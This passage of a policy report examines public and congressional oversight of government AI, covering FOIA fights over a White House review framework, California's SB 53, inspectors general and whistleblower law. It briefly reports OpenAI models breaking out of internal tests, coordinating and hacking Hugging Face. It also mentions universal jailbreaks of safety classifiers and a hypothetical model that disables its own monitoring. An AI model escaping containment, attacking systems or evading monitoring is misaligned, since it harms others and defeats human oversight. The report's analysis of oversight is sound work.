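The index is more informative than the 132 pages were. The rules for reviewing the most powerful AI models on the market are only seven pages long, so they probably leave much to officials' judgement. The messages about trusted partners begin five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was clearing organisations for early access before it had finished the rules for doing so. The messages continue for more than two weeks after the lawsuit began, which shows that the system was in regular use.

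The entry for the draft order is the most informative. The government offered it as the record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE because it contains a discussion of authorities between the cyber director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that gives the executive branch legal advice. It dates from the days between the president's rejection of the first draft and his signing of the final order. The four offices did not list a later legal opinion on the finished programmes, though one may exist.

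They listed no terms for GOLD EAGLE either. Perhaps nobody had written any down, but Protect Democracy had also sent its requests to only some of the agencies involved. It had not asked the NSA or the Department of Homeland Security, though the order gave both agencies leading roles in both programmes.

### What reporters had already found out

Journalists had a rough outline of the framework by August 4, four days after the date on it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* relied on several people briefed on the White House meetings. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), someone familiar with the briefing confirmed that the key terms had no clear definition.

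| | Reporters' sources, early August | FOIA, by October 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the framework covers | Closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, with neither term clearly defined; open models are excluded | Nothing |
| How the review works | Secure storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access, and review by officials from several offices | The framework's title, date and length |
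| Who gets early access | Nothing | 28 messages name the partners; the names are withheld |
| Legal authority | Nothing | A withheld draft order with legal advice |
| Who shaped the rules | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft | The names of two officials |

The leaks gave a better account of the framework's substance than the index in the lawsuit did, and came about twelve weeks sooner. They are also harder to rely on, because the sources were anonymous and those from invited companies had an interest in how the framework looked to competitors and customers. Fortune reported that smaller and open-source labs already feared buyers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. The index is an official account that a judge can test, and it covered the partners and the legal authority, which the leaks did not.

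### The government's reasons

There is a good case for withholding the trusted partners' names. The order describes early access as a way to protect critical infrastructure, so the partners may include operators of essential services. With a published list, a foreign intelligence service would know whose accounts to attack to reach an unreleased model skilled at hacking. The government also said it had drawn the partners from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. None of this obviously prevents it from publishing the number of partners or their industries. Protect Democracy worries that officials might reward political friends with early access, and even this limited information would help outsiders start to check for that.

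Withholding the draft order is ordinary practice under Exemption 5. The government could also argue that a voluntary programme needs little legal authority, because officials may accept access that a company chooses to offer. That argument is less convincing here because the framework came seven weeks after a compulsory shutdown.

The grounds for withholding the framework itself are weaker. The passages describing how officials store models and control access might help a thief, which would justify removing them. Exemption 5 fits poorly because the White House had declared the document complete. The exemption's privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents, but officials had already shown this one to outside companies.

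The government based its Exemption 3 claim on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Protect Democracy had wanted Congress to have the records when it debated renewing that same act. The act shields threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government, and rules written by the government do not appear to be either.

### Can an unclassified document fall under Exemption 1?

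Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information. The letter claimed that releasing the material "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". But in August the White House had seemed to treat the framework as unclassified.

The complaint treats the official's remark as an acknowledgement, but the quoted words are general, and the official may not have been speaking about the framework in particular. A judge would also be unlikely to hold the government to an anonymous comment. However, the official was explaining why the White House would not reveal the framework, and the order describes only the benchmarks as "classified".

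Officials could also have classified the document after August 3, even though they already had the request, as long as the government had not released the information to the public. A briefing for invited companies probably does not count as public release, and neither do leaks. But they would have had to conclude that releasing seven pages discussed at staff-level meetings with industry could gravely harm the country, and a judge might ask what had changed to justify classifying them.

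The most likely way to reconcile the two positions is that only a few passages are classified, such as any that draw on the benchmarks. That would support redacting those passages, but the government withheld all seven pages. According to Axios, one clause provides that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. It is hard to see how publishing that clause could damage national security. The Exemption 3 claim, though doubtful, is therefore important because it might let the government withhold the harmless parts as well.

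The government may well win, because judges usually defer to it on classification. But the court could read the seven pages in private in a few minutes, and it could ask who classified them and when. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and none has become known since.

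## Company information in government files

Protect Democracy wanted rules that officials had written. But many of the answers to the seven questions would come from a company's own documents, such as risk assessments, accident reports or test scores. Once a developer gives such a document to a federal agency, it becomes an agency record and anyone may request it. The company will usually want it kept secret, and the law mostly favors the company.

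### Exemption 4 and the Argus Leader decision

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. In FOIA cases, trade secrets are mainly production methods, such as a method for training a model. Test results, customer lists and accident reports are protected only if they qualify as confidential commercial information, so most disputes are about whether the information is "confidential".

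From 1974 to 2019, courts generally asked whether releasing a company's information would cause it substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The test changed in a case that began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in from food stamps. The department refused, lost at trial and declined to appeal. FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) describes how a grocers' trade association intervened and appealed on its own. The association lost in the appeals court but won in the Supreme Court.

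According to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the six-justice majority held that commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The majority left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Breyer, writing for the other three, would have kept a requirement that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business. He argued that a company's habit of secrecy should not be enough, because FOIA exists to give people information they cannot get elsewhere.

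A developer easily meets both conditions if it never publishes its internal test scores and shares them with an agency that has promised confidentiality. A requester's best reply is often that the company has already published the same facts, for instance in the report that accompanies a model's release.

Part of the old harm test may survive in another form. Since 2016, agencies that withhold information have had to foresee actual harm to an interest that the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about a drug company's trial data, a federal appeals court in New York took that interest to be the company's commercial or financial one and required the agency to show how release would damage it, which the agency did. A requester seeking an embarrassing report, such as one about a model that disabled its own monitoring, could argue that bad publicity alone should still not count,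 since courts before 2019 had held that it was not competitive harm. The agency might answer that the Trade Secrets Act forbids the release, in which case it need not show harm.

### How a company can block a release

When someone requests records that might contain a company's confidential information, a 1987 executive order usually requires the agency to notify the company before releasing them, give it time to object, and explain its decision in writing if it overrules the objection. The company can then sue to stop the release, in what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA suit.

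FOIA gives companies no right to block the release of their information. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that its exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but don't require them to. Companies sue under general administrative law instead, typically invoking the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Officials risk a lawsuit from the requester if they withhold too much, and a lawsuit from the company and, at least in theory, prosecution if they release too much. An industry can also keep fighting after the agency has given up, as the grocers did.

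### Statutes that shield shared information

Some statutes forbid release outright, which brings in Exemption 3.

The most important of these laws for AI at present is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, on which the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse depends. It covers signs of cyber threats, including software vulnerabilities, and measures to defend against them. Companies that share such information gain protection from lawsuits and regulatory penalties, and Inside Privacy lists exemption from FOIA among the other benefits. A developer whose model finds thousands of flaws in hospital software can therefore report them without risking the list's release to a FOIA requester. This secrecy is sensible while the flaws remain unpatched. The act is much less suited to a general report on a model's abilities.

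These protections expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews them. They have already lapsed twice, from September 30 to November 12, 2025, and for several days after January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). Congress passed the latest extension in a stopgap budget. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) names Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, as a persistent opponent of simple renewals. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to run through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). If the protections lapse again, the act will still protect from disclosure whatever companies shared while it was in force.

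Other protections have no such deadline. A 2002 law protects what companies voluntarily tell the Department of Homeland Security about critical infrastructure. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 protects licence applications and related material, so requesters may be unable to get some of what Anthropic gave the Commerce Department during the June shutdown.

### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

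The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The institute announced that the agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, but it did not publish the texts, and no copy released under FOIA is widely known. Outsiders therefore do not know exactly what the government promised to keep secret, or for how long.

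Developers have revealed a little about what they share with governments. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and its British counterpart non-public versions of their classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for misuse. Government testers found several ways around them, including "universal" jailbreaks, which defeat safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences.

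Exemption 4 would easily cover the classifiers. It fits CAISI's own findings less well, since a score that officials produce is not information obtained from a company. CAISI could withhold such a score only to the extent that it would reveal something the company supplied. But a law on cooperative research agreements, which let federal laboratories work jointly with companies, can protect much of what Exemption 4 does not. Under that law, a laboratory may protect the results of joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. A request for only CAISI's agreements with companies would be harder to refuse in full, and the agreements would show whether they fall under this law.

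### What California publishes and what it keeps

California law specifies in advance what developers must publish and exempts most other reports from public records requests. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table lists the main documents that California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires from these developers and from the state.

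| Document | Timing | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change | The public |
| Transparency report on a new model, with summaries of risk assessments and their results | By the model's release | The public |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other officials |
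| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Staff of the same office who need to know |
| Anonymised summary of all incidents | Yearly from January 1, 2027 | The legislature and the governor |

If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

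Developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The description is a little like a Vaughn index, except that only the state's attorney general can sue to penalise a developer for an inadequate document.

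A developer must publish the transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so a company that built AGI and kept it in-house would not have to publish one. Its general framework would still be on its website, but its assessment of that system would go to the state in confidence.

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and certain reports from employees from the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to FOIA. The legislature reasoned that these records "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or compromise the response to an incident. That fairly describes some reports, but the exemption covers all of them in full and has no end date. By contrast, an official applying FOIA's Exemption 4 must at least look for parts that can be released.

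Two less noticed provisions of the California law would matter if the leading developer became a federal contractor. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A federal agency could in principle write a secrecy clause that blocked even the developer's confidential reports to the state.

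New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with SB 53 and an Illinois law as measures based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and issue annual reports. Charnock and colleagues count it among the laws requiring private reports on internal use, so the public must again rely on officials for information about that use. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so it has produced no records yet.

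### SB 53's first year

California has not yet published a summary of incidents either. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, gives January 1, 2027 as the first due date and lists nothing filed. The summary may contain little information, because so few companies are large enough to fall under the main duties that any detail could identify one.

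The published documents have been more useful. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI disputed this, and no enforcement action had become public by early December. The group could check the release against the framework only because both the framework and the company's account of the model were public.

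The confidential reporting system failed its first big test because the law did not require a report. In July, OpenAI models broke out during internal tests and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A state emergency official told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

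OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and later asked California to toughen the law (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says the state will need to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. On November 18, state officials proposed wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Wider reporting would give the state more information, but the public could not read any of the reports unless the legislature also narrowed the records exemption.

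### What secrecy buys

A company that shares information voluntarily has some bargaining power because it can stop. Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) notes that the government had long promised grocers privacy to persuade them to join the food stamp programme and report their sales. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that the Supreme Court's decision in the case could make some companies more willing to share information with the government.

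There is little evidence on how much more companies share with legal protection. When the 2015 act lapsed in autumn 2025, officials, executives and security experts warned that the government might be receiving less information, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Nobody seems to have published a count, and the companies had an interest in getting their legal protection back. Still, a developer plausibly would not lend CAISI an unreleased model if a rival could request the results.

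The argument for secrecy is weaker when reports are compulsory, since a developer must file them whether or not the state promises to keep them secret. Secrecy may still make the reports more candid, because the developer is the first to judge whether an event counts as an incident, and SB 53 asks for only a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A company that expected its report to become public might interpret the law narrowly and write as little as possible.

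But if only officials can read a report, they may misjudge it, and nobody outside can tell whether they acted on it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another independent AI safety group, to investigate. They went through about 1,300 transcripts and published an account of how the models had coordinated. Protect Democracy points out that the public had this account and OpenAI's 37-page technical report within roughly six weeks, and that other companies and evaluators could start work on the same weakness. A confidential filing in Sacramento would not have given outsiders this information.

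Some of the conflict is only about timing. A list of unpatched flaws that is dangerous today may be harmless in a year. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers first tell regulators how an internal model is related to their public ones, then publish that information after a short delay. Legislators could add similar time limits to the exemptions, as Congress did with the five-year limit for cooperative research. Delay would be unsuitable for an agreement that gave an agency early or exclusive use of AGI, because voters and legislators would need to know about it while they could still object.

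## Classified briefings to Congress and inspectors general

When an agency classifies a programme, FOIA requests reveal little about it. Members of Congress and inspectors general can still examine it, because agencies must give Congress classified briefings and inspectors general work inside the agencies they oversee. They would have to scrutinise a classified AGI project on the public's behalf. Their effectiveness would depend on how much the agency must tell them and what they can do with the information.

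### What agencies must tell Congress

The House and Senate intelligence committees grew out of investigations that Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike led in the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). The armed services and appropriations committees oversee the Defense Department. The table shows whom the executive branch must tell about a secret programme and how far it can narrow that audience.

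| Kind of programme | Who must hear of it | Smallest audience allowed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence activity other than covert action | Both intelligence committees | The committees' four leaders, by custom | Normally within 14 days of the agency's decision to report it |
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees | Eight congressional leaders | Normally beforehand |
| Special access programme at the Defense Department | The armed services and appropriations committees | The chair and senior minority member of each | 30 days before it starts, then yearly |
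| Secret programme that no other reporting law covers | The party leaders in the House and Senate, four people in all | The same four | 30 days before it starts, then yearly |

The law requires intelligence agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) lists examples of what they should report, such as serious failures and collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones. An AI system that could break into foreign networks on its own would seem to qualify. But each agency decides which of its activities are significant enough to report.

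Covert action means secret attempts to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad. The president must approve each action in a written finding. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may show the finding only to the "Gang of Eight", the four leaders of the intelligence committees and the four party leaders of the House and Senate. Congress allowed this restriction in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. After 180 days, the president must open the finding to all members of the committees or explain why not. Training an AGI system would not be covert action under this definition, but using one to spread disinformation in another country could be.

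At the Pentagon, an AGI project would more likely be a special access programme, which admits only people on an approved list, even among those with the right clearance. Under the U.S. Code, the defence secretary can leave details out of the reports on such a programme if including them would harm national security, but must then give them to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. Perhaps no more than a dozen members of Congress therefore know about these "waived" programmes. The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* covers a less formal type of restricted programme. It lets the secretary start one without the 30-day wait if delay would cause "exceptionally grave damage", and tell the committees up to ten days after the start.

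In 2022 Congress extended oversight to programmes outside all these rules, including any that a president sets up directly. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* requires the responsible official to give the four party leaders a short description of each programme and its past and projected costs. Nobody may spend money on a programme until the leaders have been briefed. If the president's closest advisers, whom FOIA does not cover, ran an AGI project from the White House, those four leaders might be the only outsiders with a right to hear about it.

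Congress also learns about secret programmes through the budget. It puts the amounts for individual programmes in classified annexes to spending and authorization bills, which members can read in secure rooms. The public sees a total for national intelligence and few details. The annexes give Congress its strongest control over a secret programme, because it can use them to cut the programme's money or attach conditions to it.

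### What a briefed member can do

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do, and the most restricted briefings usually exclude staff. When an agency briefs only the four leaders of the intelligence committees, it does so orally, with no written record or note-taking, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). No statute provides for these briefings, but committee leaders have accepted them. A senator might hear for half an hour about a model's ability to design weapons and then have to judge the matter from memory, without consulting an expert.

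The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in debate. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel relied on this when he read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. A member who revealed classified information about an AGI programme in the same way could still lose a committee seat or face expulsion, and agencies might tell other members less afterwards. The intelligence committees can also vote to publish classified information. If the president objects, the full House or Senate must decide, and neither is known to have overruled a president.

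Most worried members therefore work in private or drop hints. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned on the Senate floor that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not tell them what the interpretation was. They found out two years later, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents showing the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of people.

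### How the Manhattan Project got its money

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, President Roosevelt approved full-scale work on the atomic bomb on December 28, 1942, and the work eventually cost more than $2 billion. Congress had to provide the money, but the War Department did not want to say what it was for.

A memo by Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, explains how the War Department paid for the Manhattan Project. The money came from funds Congress had voted for the Army Corps of Engineers and for "Expediting Production", a broad heading that Patterson supervised. When these funds ran low, officials met a House appropriations subcommittee in secret, mentioned the project in general terms, and said it was the reason for the large requests. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, testified off the record.

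House leaders learned the project's real purpose in February 1944, about fourteen months after Roosevelt approved it, and Senate leaders learned it that June. That year Congress authorized $800 million for the bomb, roughly $12 billion in today's money, through an innocuous clause in a bill. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts the number of legislators who knew at eight. Patterson's memo suggests that more legislators knew something big was going on. The subcommittee had heard about the project in outline, and members had picked up "a good deal" from constituents, unsurprisingly, since the project employed more than 100,000 people.

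Congressional leaders told colleagues that spending on the Manhattan Project was part of the war effort and beyond questioning, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about it, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to stop. Truman learned what the money was for only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before he ordered the bomb's use.

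The few members of Congress who knew about the Manhattan Project could approve the money, but there was no real debate on whether to build the atomic bomb or how to use it. There were strong reasons for the secrecy, since the country was at war and feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

An AGI project would be harder to hide in a budget, because the cash that OpenAI alone reportedly expected to burn in 2026 is nearly four times the 1944 sum in today's money. But a government that relied on a company would not need to ask Congress for most of the funding, since private investors would already have paid for the chips and the researchers. Congress might see only a modest contract for access.

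### Two later cases

After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began intercepting some Americans' international communications without warrants, and the White House told only a few congressional leaders. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme, much less endorse it. He kept a copy in a safe. The interceptions continued, and most of Congress learned of them from the *New York Times* in December 2005.

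The White House had doubtful legal grounds for telling so few people. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, reported that Dennis Blair, a later director of national intelligence, told the Senate the programme had not been covert action and should not have fallen under the Gang of Eight rule. The leaders had no independent way to settle that question at the time. They would be in a worse position with an AI system, because understanding a test result may take more technical knowledge than understanding a wiretap.

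Closed oversight of the CIA's secret detention of terrorism suspects worked better, though slowly. It too began with briefings for a few leaders. In 2009 the Senate intelligence committee opened a full investigation, and its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, which described brutal interrogations and concluded that the agency had misled Congress and the White House about how well they worked. No outside requester could have forced the CIA to open so many files. But the programme had already ended when the investigation began, the public waited more than five years for the results, and the full report of about 6,700 pages is still classified. The CIA's own inspector general also confirmed that the agency had searched computers the committee's staff were using.

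### What inspectors general can do

Unlike a briefed senator, an inspector general has a permanent staff of auditors and investigators. More than 70 federal agencies and programmes have an inspector general by law. The president nominates 36 of these inspectors general, subject to Senate confirmation (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2025), and agency heads appoint most of the others.

Inspectors general have a legal right to their agency's records and can subpoena documents from outside the government. If a contractor built AGI for an agency, the inspector general could demand test transcripts or access logs that FOIA does not cover. Most inspectors general cannot force people outside the government to testify, though the Pentagon's can. Inspectors general also receive complaints from employees, who may be the first to notice a problem.

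In general, no agency official may stop an inspector general from opening an inquiry, carrying it out or issuing a subpoena, as NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* notes. The law makes exceptions for several departments and agencies that handle secrets. The defence secretary can halt an audit or investigation that needs access to intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans, if necessary to protect national security. The CIA director has a similar power. The Pentagon's inspector general must report such a halt to Congress within 30 days, and the CIA director must do so within seven. A defence secretary could therefore lawfully keep auditors away from an AGI project, but some members of Congress would find out.

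Inspectors general report on their work every six months. According to Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026), the inspector general gives the report to the head of the agency, who may not edit it and has 30 days to send it to Congress and another 60 to make it public. For especially serious problems, the agency head must pass the inspector general's letter to Congress within seven days. Individual audits usually appear online, but if an audit is secret, the public may get only a redacted version or a title.

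### The removals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each removal, and Trump gave neither. Government Executive (2025) reported that the White House called the officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

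Eight of the fired inspectors general sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department. On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law. "That much is obvious," she wrote, as quoted by CBS News. But she refused to reinstate them because he could fire them again after giving Congress 30 days' notice. She postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court had decided whether the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause.

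The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June 2026 that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the officials who use it. The decision dealt only with the commission. The law on inspectors general limits only how a president may remove them, so its notice requirement could survive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* shows that the inspectors general's case resumed in July 2026, and no final judgment is known. Whatever the outcome, a president can give 30 days' notice and then remove an inspector general who asks unwelcome questions.

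### The offices in 2026

The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found that the inspectors general of the cabinet departments issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports in the half-year to March 2026 than in 2020–2024. By May their staffs were on average 19% smaller than in December 2024. A 43-day government shutdown during that half-year probably accounts for some of the decline, but investigations fell most at the three departments that had lost the largest share of their staff, so the shutdown is not the only cause. The number of reports also does not measure their quality.

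Some of the new inspectors general also see the job differently. Cheryl Mason advised the secretary of veterans affairs before becoming his department's inspector general. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that she cut whole sections from a report and stopped her staff from briefing Congress before publication. In an interview, she confirmed that she now briefs the committees only on request, when a report comes out, and said that her office was still independent. The acting inspector general for housing was recorded telling staff that Congress had wanted someone in his position to be "the strong right arm of the secretary". Much of the rest of the NOTUS account relies on anonymous employees.

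In December 2025, the Senate confirmed Platte Moring to replace Storch as the Defense Department's inspector general. Moring was previously the department's deputy general counsel, according to Government Executive (2026). That experience may help him understand secret programmes, but it also means he used to give legal advice to the department he now investigates.

Other inspector general posts stayed empty for long periods. At one point more than 55% of the presidentially appointed posts were vacant, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*. The White House budget office also withheld money from the council that trains inspectors general and runs their shared website. In early December 2026, Senate committees took up six nominees in a single week, before Democrats take the majority in January (Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through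 the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026)).

Departments have also become more willing to refuse access. The Department of Homeland Security delayed or denied its inspector general's requests more than 20 times in six months of 2025, sometimes citing "management preference". According to Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability*, the inspector general told Congress in March 2026 that the department's "intransigence" was holding up a criminal investigation with national security implications. He had a legal right to the records, but he could do little more than complain to Congress.

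### What official audits have revealed about government AI

The Pentagon's inspector general has published the most on military AI. Its May 7, 2026 report covered Advana, a platform that gathers data from 437 of the department's systems for analysis. The department's AI office had not applied several required controls to incoming data, according to MeriTalk, a technology news site. Poor controls could let unreliable data into military decisions, and an AI system using the same data would repeat the errors. On June 29, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026) announced a follow-up evaluation of earlier recommendations about AI. DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The notice went to the department's heads of research, personnel and information technology, the armed forces' auditors,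 and the agency that analyses satellite images.

These are useful checks on management, but they provide almost no information on the seven questions an outsider would ask of an AGI holder. A reader learns that data controls were weak, but not what the department's strongest system can do, who commands it or which companies have agreements to supply it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has revealed more about civilian AI. In July 2025 it reported that uses of AI at 11 agencies had almost doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. GAO could count these uses because civilian agencies must publish lists of their AI systems. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so no comparable public figure exists for them. A GAO employee told NOTUS that the office had dropped plans for a couple of inquiries because they "were not going to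 go anywhere", and some agencies will not answer inquiries that Democratic members of Congress began.

Congressional committees have mostly asked for information rather than published it. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that might lead to AGI, and to report to the defence committees by January 31, 2027. No congressional committee is known to have published an account of what the most capable AI in a classified programme can do.

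### Can they stand in for the public?

Defenders of closed oversight argue that only cleared investigators can do the job, because a public report on a secret model would have to omit the test results and security measures that matter most. A cleared investigator can read them in full, question the people who produced them and return a year later. The interrogation report shows how much investigators can uncover this way. Another strength is that each restricted list includes leaders of both parties, so a president cannot lawfully brief only allies.

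That is a good argument for leaving technical details to these bodies, but it is less convincing for questions about power. Suppose the president's advisers had sole command of an AGI system and the four party leaders knew. The two from the opposing party could object in private and try to block the funding. They could not tell voters why, and they might not be able to persuade their own colleagues, who would not know about the arrangement either. If the advisers never reported the project, nobody on the briefing list would know to ask about it. An inspector general might find out, but the president can replace inspectors general.

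The public also cannot tell whether closed oversight is taking place. Congress could make this easier to judge without revealing secrets. It could publish the number of waived programmes each year, say whether any agency head had halted an inspector general's inquiry, and confirm that members had been briefed on the most advanced AI in government hands. A foreign intelligence service would learn little from these facts, though an agency might make the mosaic argument that even a count reveals something.

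Few auditors or legislators have the expertise to judge whether a model is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving a government AGI project specialised auditors, in addition to the usual government oversight, and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Technical staff would report to both groups at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. An inspector general or a committee could then work from assessments by people who understand the system. Those people would need protection from dismissal, but it is unclear how much Congress can give them, because the Supreme Court left open whether a president can directly remove officials whom agency heads appoint.

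## Whistleblowers in government and among its contractors

Suppose an engineer on a government AGI project discovers that managers have hidden a test in which the model switched off its own monitoring, or that an official is using the model to compile files on political opponents. Auditors and committees may never find out unless she tells them. Her legal options depend on who employs her and whether the information is classified.

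| Her employer | Main protection | Where she can turn if managers punish her |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian agency, such as the Energy Department | Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | An outside investigator, an independent board, then a federal appeals court |
| An intelligence agency, such as the NSA | Intelligence whistleblower laws | Inspectors general |
| A contractor for a civilian agency or the Pentagon | Defence authorization act for fiscal 2013 | The agency's inspector general and head, then a federal trial court |
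| A contractor for an intelligence agency | Intelligence whistleblower laws, extended in 2018 | Inspectors general |

### The Whistleblower Protection Act

The 1989 act bars managers from punishing most federal civil servants for revealing what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, abuse of authority, serious waste or mismanagement, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), the engineer's belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer with the same facts could reasonably agree with her, so she does not have to prove her case. The act does not protect simple disagreement with a lawful policy, so a complaint that the project is moving too fast would be weaker than one about the buried test.

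A government employee can take information that is not secret to anyone, including a reporter. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal fired for telling a journalist that his agency was cutting back its protection of flights. The agency's regulations banned the disclosure, but the court held that only a statute could remove his protection. An agency therefore could not silence its AI staff just by writing a secrecy rule, although a law such as the Trade Secrets Act might stop them from revealing a supplier's data.

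The engineer may lawfully disclose classified information to far fewer people. She may take it to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal employees. The act also protects her if she takes it to Congress, provided that an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources and methods.

If managers retaliate against a federal employee for whistleblowing, the Office of Special Counsel can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to reverse the punishment. She can go to the board herself if the office drops her case or 120 days pass. The president has some influence over both bodies. In 2025 President Trump removed the head of the office and a member of the board, and the board then spent months without enough members to decide appeals.

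The act does not cover employees of the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and several other intelligence agencies. The president can also exclude any unit that mainly does foreign intelligence or counterintelligence work, but only before managers take action against the employee. Moving an AGI project from the Energy Department to the NSA would therefore remove its staff from the act's protection, as well as making its records harder to request.

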